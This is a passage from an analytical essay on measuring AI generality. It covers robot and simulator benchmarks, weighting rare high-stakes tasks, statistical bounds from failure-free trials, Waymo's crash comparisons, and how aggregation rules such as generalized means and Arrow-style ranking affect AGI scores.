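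In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) compared how well people and language models could control a small wheeled robot. They chose a robot with no arms so that fine motor control wouldn't matter. The tasks were to find a delivery, work out which bag contained butter and take it to someone. The models could drive the robot, take photos, read a map and send messages. Three people had the same tools through a web page and didn't know the tasks or the layout of the building in advance. Each model attempted every task five times.

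| Task | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro (best model) |
|---|---|---|
| Find the packages | 100% | 100% |
| Identify the bag with butter | 100% | 40% |
| Notice that the recipient has moved | 100% | 0% |
| Wait until the recipient confirms pickup | 67% | 20% |
| Plan a route in several stages | 100% | 40% |
| Do the whole delivery | 100% | 40% |
| **Average** | **95%** | **40%** |

At most 5 points of the model's shortfall can come from limits that also stopped the people, so the model's own limits account for nearly all of it. The interface probably didn't cause the gap by favouring people, since Sharrock and colleagues designed it to be easy for language models. With only three operators, one more human failure would have lowered the average by almost 6 points, but that is small compared with a gap of 55 points. Newer models may have closed much of the gap since 2025, but the method remains useful.

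In another comparison, Anthropic had teams of people try to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 worked without human help and was about 20 times faster than the fastest team on all the tasks the participants had completed. It still struggled to move the ball precisely.

Remote operation is harder to use as a baseline for a robot with hands. People would do badly if they had to type a number for every joint, but gloves that track their fingers might give them an advantage the model doesn't have. A fair test would state how long the operators had practised, since practice affects their results, and would let them and the model see the same images. Even then, the test would only roughly separate the robot's limits from the controller's, because a skilled operator can compensate for a clumsy hand.

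### One factory task

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. The company tried it with Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by Apptronik, on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany.

*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) describes a robot that picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the production line needed. One model kept track of the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Together they succeeded 96% of the time, but Google DeepMind didn't disclose how many trials it ran, how long they took or how fast the line moved.

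The 96% figure is more precise if it comes from more trials. If the robot succeeded 24 times out of 25, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80% to 99%. With 960 successes out of 1,000, the range would be about 95–97%. The definition of a success also matters. If the 96% refers to single brackets and failures are independent, the robot would fill a container of 20 brackets without error only 44% of the time.

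Results on other tasks were less even. Google DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports that the model closed the lid of a toolbox 93% of the time (up from 0% for the previous model), took a hanging cup down and put it on a table 75% of the time (up from 29%), and swept rubbish into a dustpan 52% of the time (up from 0%). These are big improvements, but someone who knew only the bracket result would expect the robot to sweep better than it does.

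A factory can keep the parts, bins and lighting much the same from day to day. Cups are kept in different places in different homes, laundry has no fixed shape and a child may walk past. A building site changes as the building goes up, the ground is uneven and other people's work gets in the way. As with driving, a rare mistake there can injure somebody. Success with brackets on a factory line is therefore good evidence about similar factory jobs, but weak evidence about homes or building sites. Repeating the trials on the same line, or in a single kitchen, wouldn't help much because it wouldn't test the system in new places.

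### Ten tasks in a simulator

Simulators make it easy to test physical tasks in different settings. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. For each of ten tasks, a model gets five practice attempts and keeps only the notes and code it writes. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

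GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2. It succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, and every model succeeded every time at walking to a goal. These four tasks account for 40 of Astra's 61 successes. At the other six, it succeeded in 21 of 60 attempts, or 35%. In 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

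The results fit the pattern Moravec described, though walking no longer does. The overall score of 61% depends heavily on the mix of tasks, so it would badly mislead a household that mainly wants help with dishes and laundry. If people given the same practice with the same simulated robot also failed at the laundry, the likely cause would be the robot's hands or the simulator.

Simulators can also make a system look more capable by giving it more chances. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* covers 12 existing benchmarks, most of which included demonstrations that Astra could study first. On RoboDojo, a set of tabletop tasks, allowing ten times the usual number of steps roughly tripled Astra's success rate, to 81.9%. The paper also reports tests on eight real robot set-ups, where extra steps helped much less because of safety rules, mechanical limits and the need to act in real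 time. Astra was good at picking things up from a table, but still had difficulty with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks.

### The broadest robot batteries

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from several robot benchmarks into one index. General language models now hold the top two places in it, ahead of every system built specifically for robots. But in the October test that 新智元 reported, a specialised system beat all four general models at complex movements such as opening doors and pouring. Newer models, different tasks or both could explain the difference.

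Progress has been fast on the five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025. The best system could reliably do a quarter of their tasks in August 2026, meaning in at least four attempts out of five, and 43% by November. However, the top language model finishes only one in ten of the hardest tasks on a benchmark with real robots, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computation. Playground projects that the model would finish about nine in ten of these tasks within a year at the pace since September, but only about a quarter at the pace of the past two years. Three months is too short to show which pace will last.

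*Robots' Last Exam*, which opened to the public in November 2026, comes closer to paid work. It starts with ten scenes from real workplaces, including making milk tea and coffee and working as a cashier. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored zero on handling objects, according to 新浪科技's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026). Those scores don't show how close either model came or whether a person could have done the work with the same robot.

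The researchers who tested Astra on 12 benchmarks also built a prototype benchmark. They start from what people need, state the tasks as people naturally would and judge whether the outcome is useful. The system gets no demonstrations, and the simulated world keeps moving while it thinks, so Astra's view of the scene could be out of date by the time it acted. A simulator that waits for each move would hide this problem. The design matches the conditions in a stranger's kitchen better than most robot benchmarks do, but reliable judging and realistic simulation are still difficult.

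Most tasks in these batteries involve tabletop handling, household chores or navigation. Rewiring a house or lifting a patient into bed is harder to simulate and more dangerous to try with a real robot, so a designer who wants to cover physical work in general has very little evidence about some of the jobs that most need a body.

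## Weighting rare and high-stakes tasks

A nurse may help hundreds of patients out of bed before one of them collapses, and an accountant may check ordinary accounts for years before finding a fraud. Handling such events is a tiny share of either job, but it is a large part of why employers want trained staff. A test battery that includes these rare tasks still needs a rule for how much weight to give them.

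### Four sets of weights

If sᵢ is a system's success rate on one kind of task and wᵢ is the weight of that kind, the weighted score is

S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Equal weights, such as 10% for each of ten abilities, don't reflect how often each kind of task comes up. Frequency weights use each kind of task's share of all tasks. Weighting by money multiplies that share by the price of one task, and weighting by stakes multiplies it by the loss from one failure. If S is the score weighted by stakes, 1 − S is the expected loss from the system's failures as a fraction of the loss if it failed every task.

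Suppose 99.9% of tasks are routine with a stake of 1, and 0.1% are emergencies with a stake of 1,000. An emergency pays five times as much as a routine task. System A does every routine task correctly and fails every emergency. System B handles every emergency but fails 10% of routine tasks.

| Weights | Share of weight on emergencies | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for both kinds | 50% | 50% | 95% |
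| Frequency | 0.1% | 99.9% | 90% |
| Money | 0.5% | 99.5% | 90% |
| Stakes | 50% | 50% | 95% |

By stakes, A scores 0.999 / (0.999 + 0.001 × 1,000), or just under 50%. It beats B easily by frequency and loses badly by stakes. (Equal weights give the same result as stakes here only because emergencies are about 1,000 times rarer and 1,000 times costlier.)

Wages are a poor measure of a task's stakes because most people are paid for their time, whatever happens during it. A lifeguard earns the same on a day with a rescue as on a day without one.

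Weighting tasks by their stakes requires someone to estimate those stakes, and the estimate can change the score dramatically. Suppose system A completes every routine task but fails every emergency, and one task in 1,000 is an emergency. If each routine task has a stake of 1, A scores 91% when an emergency has a stake of 100, but 9% when it has a stake of 10,000. Few people could estimate the stake of a rare disaster to within a factor of ten, so a designer who weights by stakes should publish the score for a range of values. If one kind of failure has an unlimited stake, the score becomes the success rate on that kind of task alone.

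### What a clean record proves

A random sample of tasks may contain no emergencies. If one task in 1,000 is an emergency, a random sample of 220 tasks, the size of GDPval's public set, has an 80% chance of including none.

Even a perfect result leaves room for rare failures. If a system fails each trial independently with probability p, its chance of getting through n trials without a failure is

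(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting the probability of n trials without a failure, (1 − p)^n, to 5% and solving for the failure rate p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. They credit it to Hanley and recommend it for n above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above about 3%, but not one of 2%.

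A tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate of one in 10,000. The trials also have to be independent draws from the tasks in question, because running the same simulated fire 30,000 times shows only that the system can handle that fire.

Small tests usually underestimate how often rare failures occur. If the true failure rate is one in 10,000, a test with 1,000 trials has a 90% chance of finding no failures and putting the rate at zero, the same result a system that never fails would get. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022), a paper on testing autonomous vehicles, warns that this underestimate is dangerous and extremely hard to detect.

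### Testing emergencies more often than they happen

The usual remedy is to oversample, which means testing rare cases more often than they occur and correcting for it afterwards. The weight of each result is

share of that kind in real life / share of that kind in the test

Take a test with 500 routine tasks and 500 emergencies, using the shares from the earlier example. Each routine result gets a weight of 0.999/0.5, or about 2, and each emergency result a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. If a system fails 5 of the routine tasks and 100 of the emergencies, its corrected failure rate by frequency is

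0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 20% = 1.02%

The uncorrected failure rate is 10.5%, or 105 failures in 1,000 tasks. It greatly overestimates how often the system fails, but it almost exactly matches the failure rate weighted by stakes, because emergencies account for half of the stakes and half of the test. A designer who draws tasks in proportion to frequency times stakes can therefore use the plain average to estimate the stakes-weighted rate.

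The 20% failure rate on emergencies is accurate to within about 3.5 percentage points. Collecting 500 emergencies by random sampling would take about half a million tasks.

Oversampling has two weaknesses. Correcting for it requires knowing the real frequency of each kind of case. If emergencies are twice as common as the designer thinks, their weight should be twice as large. More seriously, no weight can correct for a kind of emergency that is missing from the test. If the test includes only a few cases of a given kind, each one gets a huge weight, so the estimate is usually too low and occasionally far too high.

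### Where the rare cases come from

People who study jobs to design training or hiring tests have long faced this problem. In *job analysis*, they list the tasks in a job and ask workers to rate how often they do each one and how important it is. O\*NET collects both ratings, using a seven-point scale for frequency, from once a year or less to hourly or more, and a five-point scale for importance.

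Analysts sometimes multiply a task's frequency rating by its importance rating, which gives emergencies too little weight. A yearly emergency with the top importance rating gets 1 × 5 = 5, while an hourly task of middling importance gets 7 × 3 = 21. But a person who does a task every working hour does it about 2,000 times a year. If failing in the emergency does 5,000 times as much harm as failing at the hourly task, the emergency deserves two and a half times the hourly task's weight, but the ratings give it about a quarter. A scale from 1 to 5 can't represent a difference that large. It is safer to use the importance rating by itself to flag tasks for oversampling, and to estimate frequency and harm separately.

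Ratings also cover only the tasks already on the list. In 1954, the psychologist John Flanagan, who had worked on selecting pilots for the US Army Air Forces, described a way to find others. In his *critical incident technique*, investigators ask people to recall occasions when somebody's action clearly helped or harmed the outcome. Hospital staff, for example, might recall a nurse questioning a wrong dose or silencing an alarm that mattered.

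Incidents collected in this way make good test tasks because they are specific and real, and many would never appear in a list of ordinary duties. They don't show how often such incidents happen, though, and people remember dramatic cases better than dull ones, so the designer has to get frequencies from another source, such as logs or accident records.

### Driving as the best-measured case

Driving has unusually good accident records, and its worst failures are very rare. In 2013, the US had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe.

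| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than people's, if the cars have no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The cars' own rate to within 20%, if it equals people's | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Rate 20% lower than people's, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

The first row follows from the 3/n rule, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million miles is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far and about 500 years to drive 11 billion miles. For an improvement of 5% instead of 20%, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers couldn't prove safety by test-driving alone before releasing their cars.

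Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. By Waymo's figures, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas (0.67 per million miles, compared with 3.77). They were in 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. Because 3 is such a low count, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%, but even 85% would be a big improvement.

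The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reached similar results for an earlier period. Its paper *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute excluded incidents too minor for a person to report to the police, which left 22% of the 736 relevant crashes in the federal data for all companies. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The reduction in police-reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate rates for them.

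Across the two analyses, Waymo's advantage grows with severity, from 68% for police-reportable crashes to about 82% for injuries and 95% for serious injuries. The analyses cover different periods and use different methods, but the pattern suggests that counting every crash equally understates how much safer the cars are.

Deaths are still too rare to compare, as Waymo acknowledges. At the national rate for 2013, 271.3 million miles would involve about three deaths. Even if there had been none, the distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed. The national rate also includes freeways, which Waymo's comparison leaves out.

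Both the cars' routes and the human crash rate affect the comparison. Human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in the parts of San Francisco where Waymo operates as in its parts of Phoenix. Waymo therefore weights the human rates by where its own cars drive, the same kind of correction used for an oversampled test. It can't correct for every difference. Data on human mileage don't show the time of day, for example. None of its current cities gets much snow, and analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

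Waymo argues that its cars now regularly meet many unusual situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car, and that their crash rate would be much higher if they couldn't handle them. This is convincing for situations that come up every few million miles, but failures in a situation that comes up once in a billion miles would hardly affect the rate. The cars can also request information from a person in uncommon situations. This is sensible for safety, but it means the crash record measures the cars and their human helpers together, especially in rare cases.

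To learn about deaths sooner, Waymo's researchers used something close to critical incidents. They reconstructed fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their system in each driver's place. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But the set includes only cases where people failed, so it would miss any situation that people handle easily and the system doesn't.

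AGI Society includes Waymo's crash comparisons among the many tests it sets beside claims that GPT-6 Astra is AGI. But Waymo's record is evidence about Waymo's system, not about GPT-6 Astra, and it took hundreds of millions of miles to collect. A claim of generality covers emergencies in many other jobs, most of which have no accident records of this quality for people, let alone for machines.

### A score for the worst tasks

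An average can hide a small group of disastrous results. Majumdar therefore also defines a tail measure, which is the largest score θ for which

P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

The tail score is the score that the system reaches on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the tasks. If δ is 5% and the tail score is 0.8, the system scores 0.8 or more on at least 95% of the tasks.

The measure ignores how badly the system does on the remaining tasks. With frequency as weights, emergencies make up 0.1% of the distribution, so System A, which fails only emergencies, has a perfect tail score when δ is 1% and a score of zero when δ is 0.05%. With stakes as weights, emergencies make up half of the distribution, and the tail score is zero for any δ below about 50%. A tail measure therefore detects rare failures only if δ is smaller than their share of the weight, so the designer still has to choose the weights.

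### How small a shift can destroy generality

Majumdar's breadth axiom has the same form: the system must reach a fixed pass mark on a share 1 − δ of tasks. He claims that if a system fails any task, arbitrarily small shifts in the task distribution can make it violate the axiom. He uses the term *cliff set* for a group of failed tasks that such shifts can reach.

Whether this is true depends on the measure of generality and on what counts as a small shift. Majumdar measures the size of a shift by the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one set of tasks. For example, moving 3% of the total weight from some tasks to others is a distance of 0.03.

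Average scores are safe from tiny shifts in this sense. When scores lie between 0 and 1, the most damaging shift takes weight from tasks with a score of 1 and puts it on tasks with a score of 0. Moving a share d of the weight then lowers the average by d, and no other shift of that size can do worse. For any two distributions μ and ν,

|average under μ − average under ν| ≤ total variation distance between μ and ν

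A system that averages 80% therefore meets a 75% pass mark under every distribution within a distance of 0.05. System A's fall from 99.9% to 50% is consistent with this, because weighting tasks by stakes instead of frequency moves half the weight.

The breadth axiom also has a margin. If the axiom allows a system to fail a share δ of tasks and the system fails a share F, breaking the axiom requires moving more than δ − F of the weight onto failed tasks. With 5% of failures allowed and 2% observed, that is more than 3% of the weight. Majumdar's proof assumes a shift larger than δ, so it doesn't show that an "arbitrarily small" shift is enough. That claim does hold if the axiom allows no failures (δ = 0) or if the system is exactly at the limit (F = δ). His theorem against universal robustness has a similar gap, since its last step works only when δ is zero.

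The tail measure is more fragile when the weight on failed tasks is close to δ. Suppose δ is 5% and a system scores 0 on tasks carrying 4.9% of the weight and 1 on the rest, so its tail score is 1. If slightly more than 0.1% of the weight moves onto the failed tasks, the tail score drops to 0, although the average falls only from 95.1% to about 95%. Anyone who reports a tail score should also report it for nearby values of δ.

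Majumdar's warning is more persuasive with the *Wasserstein distance*, which he defines but doesn't use in this theorem. It measures how far tasks have to move to turn one distribution into another, given some measure of how different any two tasks are. A system might answer every question in a battery but fail each one after a slight rewording. Replacing all the questions with the reworded ones would lower its score from 100% to 0%, even though the shift is tiny by Wasserstein distance. By total variation, it is the largest shift possible, because the two batteries have no questions in common.

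A system's generality can therefore be fragile if it fails at tasks very similar to those it succeeds at. This is plausible for current systems, whose abilities are uneven, but it need not be true of every system. Testers can check a given system by rewording the tasks and changing small details.

### Whose failures set the standard

People also fail rare tasks, often because they have had little practice. If skilled people failed 40% of the emergencies in the earlier example and no routine tasks, they would score 80% when tasks are weighted by stakes. System A's 50% would still be worse, but the fair comparison is with 80% rather than 100%.

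Majumdar objects that "human-level" has no clear meaning, since people differ in ability, education and access to tools. Driving shows how much the choice of comparison group matters. Waymo mainly compares its cars with all drivers on the same roads, which is the right comparison for judging how the cars affect safety today. But that group includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers cover few miles and sober ones would have avoided all those crashes, the rate for sober drivers would be about 0.64 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing that a self-driving car matches that rate would take about 466 million miles without a death, instead of the 275 million needed for the rate among all drivers.

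Waymo also compares its system with an attentive, unimpaired driver when it tests collision avoidance. It has no crash rate for such drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while attentive and unimpaired. The US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so a car that only just beat the average in 1994 could have been far worse than average in 2013.

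There is a good case for a lenient standard when deciding when to allow autonomous cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that the cars would travel more miles and improve faster if they were widely used. A claim of generality, however, is about competence, and the Levels of AGI scale compares systems with people who have the relevant skill. That suggests using a sober, attentive driver as the standard for driving, and a doctor or nurse with emergency training as the standard for a cardiac arrest. Specifying the comparison group and the conditions answers most of Majumdar's objection.

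The 3/n rule applies to the human baseline too. IIHS could draw on 222 billion miles of human driving, but testing ten people in a laboratory can't show whether people fail once in 100 attempts or once in 10,000. For most rare tasks, the practical solution is to test people and the system on the same oversampled emergencies, much as airlines test pilots in simulators.

Drivers with the same failure rate can cause different amounts of harm, depending on whether they fail together. If each of 1,000 human drivers would fail in a different 1% of unusual situations, about ten of them would fail in any one situation. If 1,000 cars run the same software and it fails in 1% of those situations, all the cars fail in the same few situations and none fail in the rest. During a citywide power cut, such a shared failure could block every main road at once. Weighting each failure only by the harm it would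 do on its own would miss this added harm.

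## Combining many scores into one level

Turning scores into a level requires an *aggregation rule*, which combines many scores into one number, and a threshold for that number. Two people who agree on the tasks, the weights and every result can still disagree about a system's level if they choose different rules or thresholds.

Suppose one system scores 90, 90 and 30 on three groups of tasks, and another scores 65 on all three. The first has the higher average, 70, but someone who thinks a general system can't have a serious weakness will prefer the second.

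### One formula for several averages

The most common rules belong to a single family, the *generalized means*. For n scores, the formula is

M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The exponent p controls how much high scores can make up for low ones. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is n divided by the sum of 1/s. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores. As p falls toward minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

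| Rule | p | Result for 90, 90, 30 | Points gained at 90 that offset one point lost at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 70 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 62 | 3 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 54 | 9 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 30 | no number is enough |

The last column applies to small changes and equals (90/30)^(1−p). The three scores come from *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for handling long texts. *ATLAS* reports the harmonic mean as 50.6, but its formula gives 54.

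The uneven system beats the even one only under the arithmetic mean. If the pass mark is 60, the uneven system passes under the arithmetic and geometric means and fails under the other two rules.

The arithmetic mean suits tasks that don't depend on one another. An office whose AI system is bad at translation can send the translation elsewhere and still use the system for everything else. The stricter rules suit abilities that a system has to combine, as in the O-ring model, where one bad step ruins the whole product.

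### GPT-5 at 58%, 24% or zero

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fares Fourati applied these rules to the ten ability scores that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, to show how much the arithmetic mean hides the model's zero for memory storage. His mean is 58% instead of the current 57% because he used an earlier version of the scores, which gave 5 points for working memory instead of 4.

He reports 16% for the geometric mean and 0% for the harmonic mean. To avoid relying on one exponent, he also averages M_p over all exponents from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 24%. The same measure lowers GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. The result still depends on the range of exponents chosen, since averaging from 0 to 1 would give GPT-5 46%.

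Fourati notes that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, about 10–18% depending on the version, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because those results are on a different scale from the other two figures and ARC Prize picks puzzles that are hard for current systems.

### A millionth in place of a zero

Any product that includes a zero is zero, so GPT-5's true geometric mean is 0%, however good its other nine scores are. Fourati gets 16% because he replaces every zero with a tiny constant, one millionth of full marks, to keep the calculation from breaking down. As fractions, the other nine scores multiply to 0.009072, so the geometric mean is

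(0.009072 × 0.000001)^(1/10) = 0.157

With one hundredth in place of one millionth, it is

(0.009072 × 0.01)^(1/10) = 0.394

The score rises from 16% to 39% without any change in the model. The table shows how scores under the other rules change, and what would happen if GPT-5 scored 30% for memory storage.

| Rule | Zero replaced by one millionth | Zero replaced by one hundredth | Memory storage at 30% |
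|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 58% | 58% | 61% |
| Geometric mean | 16% | 39% | 55% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 9% | 50% |
| Fourati's averaged measure | 24% | 36% | 55% |

Fourati suggests treating the constant as the smallest competence a test can detect. But Hendrycks and colleagues report each ability's score in whole points out of 10, which is far too coarse to distinguish one millionth from one hundredth. The constant also affects how much progress models appear to make. Because GPT-4 scores zero on four abilities, GPT-5's geometric mean is nearly 70 times GPT-4's with a constant of one millionth, but only about four times with one hundredth.

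A designer who wants a strict rule should report a zero separately as a failure instead of averaging it with the other scores. Alternatively, the designer can base the constant on the test's measurement error and publish the score for several values of the constant.

The last column of the table shows Fourati's hypothetical successor to GPT-5, which has a modest ability to store memories. This improvement adds 3 points to the arithmetic mean and 39 to his geometric mean, so under a strict rule, one new memory feature could look like a large advance toward AGI.

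The result of a strict rule also depends on how the designer groups tasks before combining them. GPT-5 gets 70% for on-the-spot reasoning, which is a weighted arithmetic mean of its scores on five skills, including a zero for adapting to unstated rules. Fourati calculates that a weighted geometric mean of the same five scores would be 19%, and an unweighted one about 5%. An arithmetic mean is the same for any grouping, as long as each task keeps its weight.

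### When the rule changes the ranking

The choice of rule sometimes hardly affects how systems rank. *ATLAS* ranked 26 models by the harmonic mean of three scores, and switching to the arithmetic or geometric mean moved no model by more than three places. Small changes like these are expected when the same models do well on every score. A level is more sensitive to the rule than a ranking is, because a stricter rule can put every system below the threshold without changing their order.

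*Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* (2026) found larger changes on two leaderboards from HELM, Stanford's collection of tests for language models. On one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked fifth of 22 models by arithmetic mean but twelfth by lowest score, because it scored only 0.28 on a hard mathematics test. On the other, the top five by mean and the top five by lowest score had no model in common.

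The second result is probably due largely to the tests' different scales. The lowest scores came from a translation test that measures overlap with a reference translation, and even good translations score low on it. Ranking systems by their lowest score was therefore close to ranking them by translation alone. Before using the minimum, a designer has to put the tests on a common scale, such as the percentage of people that the system outperforms.

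### The benchmark lottery

The choice of tasks can change which model comes first, even when everyone uses the arithmetic mean. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) compared about 55 models on SuperGLUE, then a standard set of eight language tasks, using each of the 70 possible combinations of four tasks. Six different models came first in at least one combination, and almost 60 of the 70 rankings of the top three disagreed with one another.

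Many of the models were variations on the same design, so small differences in score could easily change their order. Scores for current systems from different companies may be further apart. But the study used tasks that researchers had already combined into one test, and a battery for generality would draw on a much wider range.

Dehghani and colleagues object to averaging for the opposite reason to Fourati. They think it is too hard on specialists, because a poor result on any one task can ruin the average of a model that is excellent at another. Their objection makes sense for someone who needs a model for one job. Fourati's objection, that averaging is too easy on specialists, is more relevant to a claim of generality, because the test should rule out specialists.

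### Tasks as voters

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining voters' rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply his theorem to AI by treating models as candidates and tasks as voters. With at least three of each, no rule that uses only rankings can satisfy all of these conditions:

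- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If one model beats another on every task, it also ranks higher overall.
- No single task always decides the overall order.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how those two compare on each task.

A popular rule, *mean win rate*, violates the last condition. It ranks models by how often they beat other models across all tasks. Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks out of five, so A ranks first. Then a third model, C, is added. On A's three tasks the order is A, B, C, and on the other two it is B, C, A. A now has six wins (three over B and three over C), while B has seven (two over A and five over C). B now ranks first, although the results between A and B haven't changed on any task. However, *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) found that mean win rate was the hardest to manipulate of the rules it tested.

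Arrow's theorem doesn't cover averages of scores, which use more information than rankings do. But averages have the weakness of treating a point on one test as worth the same as a point on another. Zhang and Hardt measured how much this matters by replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. This brings the models' scores closer together without changing their expected order, so the task has less influence on the average. They then searched for the combination of these changes that would alter the overall ranking most.

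The search reversed the order of 54% of model pairs on the OpenLLM leaderboard, whose six tasks often rank models differently. It reversed 12% on SuperGLUE, whose tasks mostly rank models the same way. Across the benchmarks that average scores, the differences between task rankings and the instability of the overall ranking had a correlation of 0.96.

These are worst cases, and the search could randomise nearly all of a task's answers, which amounts to dropping the task. When Zhang and Hardt kept at least half of the answers intact, the search still reversed 13% of pairs on OpenLLM and moved one model by about 45 places out of 100. A test of generality needs tasks that rank models differently, since tasks that always rank them the same way amount to one task. The test's designer should therefore expect an unstable ranking and publish how it changes under other weights.

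### Ways around Arrow's theorem

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) drops the first condition, that the rule must work for every possible combination of rankings. It ranks models by majority vote between each pair. The voters in the study are measures of performance, such as accuracy, speed and brevity, rather than tasks.

Majority voting can produce a cycle. On a set of logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on two. Gordienko and colleagues identify three patterns under which majority voting avoids such cycles and satisfies Arrow's remaining conditions, though the first two also require an odd number of voters.

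- *Single-peaked* rankings: the models fit on a line, for example from small to large, so that each measure has one favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side.
- *Group-separable* rankings: any set of three or more models contains a group that every measure places entirely above or entirely below the rest.
- *Near-consensus*: any two measures disagree about at most one pair of models.

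They looked for these patterns in results on 57 school and university subjects, using 3,486 combinations of models and measures. At least one pattern held in every subject for 46.5% of the combinations. When all the measures were versions of accuracy, the rankings were single-peaked in every subject 99% of the time. With one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, only 40% of the individual rankings fitted that pattern.

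The escape therefore works best where the voters largely measure the same thing, which is where a test of generality is least informative. But majority voting can produce a consistent ranking without the patterns. In a second collection of 80 datasets, only four fitted one of the patterns, but majority voting gave a consistent ranking on 40. On another 21, one model beat all the others even though the full ranking was circular. When no model beats all the others, Gordienko and colleagues recommend publishing a shortlist, which seems better than forcing an order on models that the evidence can't separate.

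### How many tasks are "most"

A ranking can't show whether even the best system is good enough, so a level needs a threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues require 100% for AGI. Since no ability can score above 100%, every generalized mean reaches 100% only when all ten abilities do, so the choice of mean doesn't affect which systems count as AGI. Fourati's criticism therefore applies to their progress figures, not to their definition of AGI.

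*Levels of AGI* counts the tasks on which a system reaches the median of skilled adults, and requires "most" of them for its Competent level. This count ignores how far above or below the median the system scores. If "most" means more than half, a system at the 51st percentile on 60% of tasks and at the bottom on the rest qualifies. A system at the 99th percentile on 49% of tasks and the 49th on the rest doesn't, although its average percentile is 73.5 and the first system's is about 31.

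How many people pass also depends heavily on what proportion counts as "most". Suppose scores on ten abilities are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, the same assumptions under which one adult in eleven is above the median on all ten. A randomly chosen adult is then equally likely to beat the median on any number of abilities from 0 to 10. About 45% of adults beat it on at least six, 27% on at least eight and 18% on at least nine. Raising the requirement from six abilities to nine therefore excludes more than half of the people who would have passed.

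The "median skilled adult" comes from a different group for each task, such as translators, accountants or programmers. If a third of adults have a skill, the median among them is at about the 83rd percentile of all adults. If one adult in a hundred has it, the median is at the 99.5th. A system that matched the skilled median on most such tasks would have a wider range of skills than any human. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately avoid this by testing what well-educated individuals can often do, rather than what they can do collectively.

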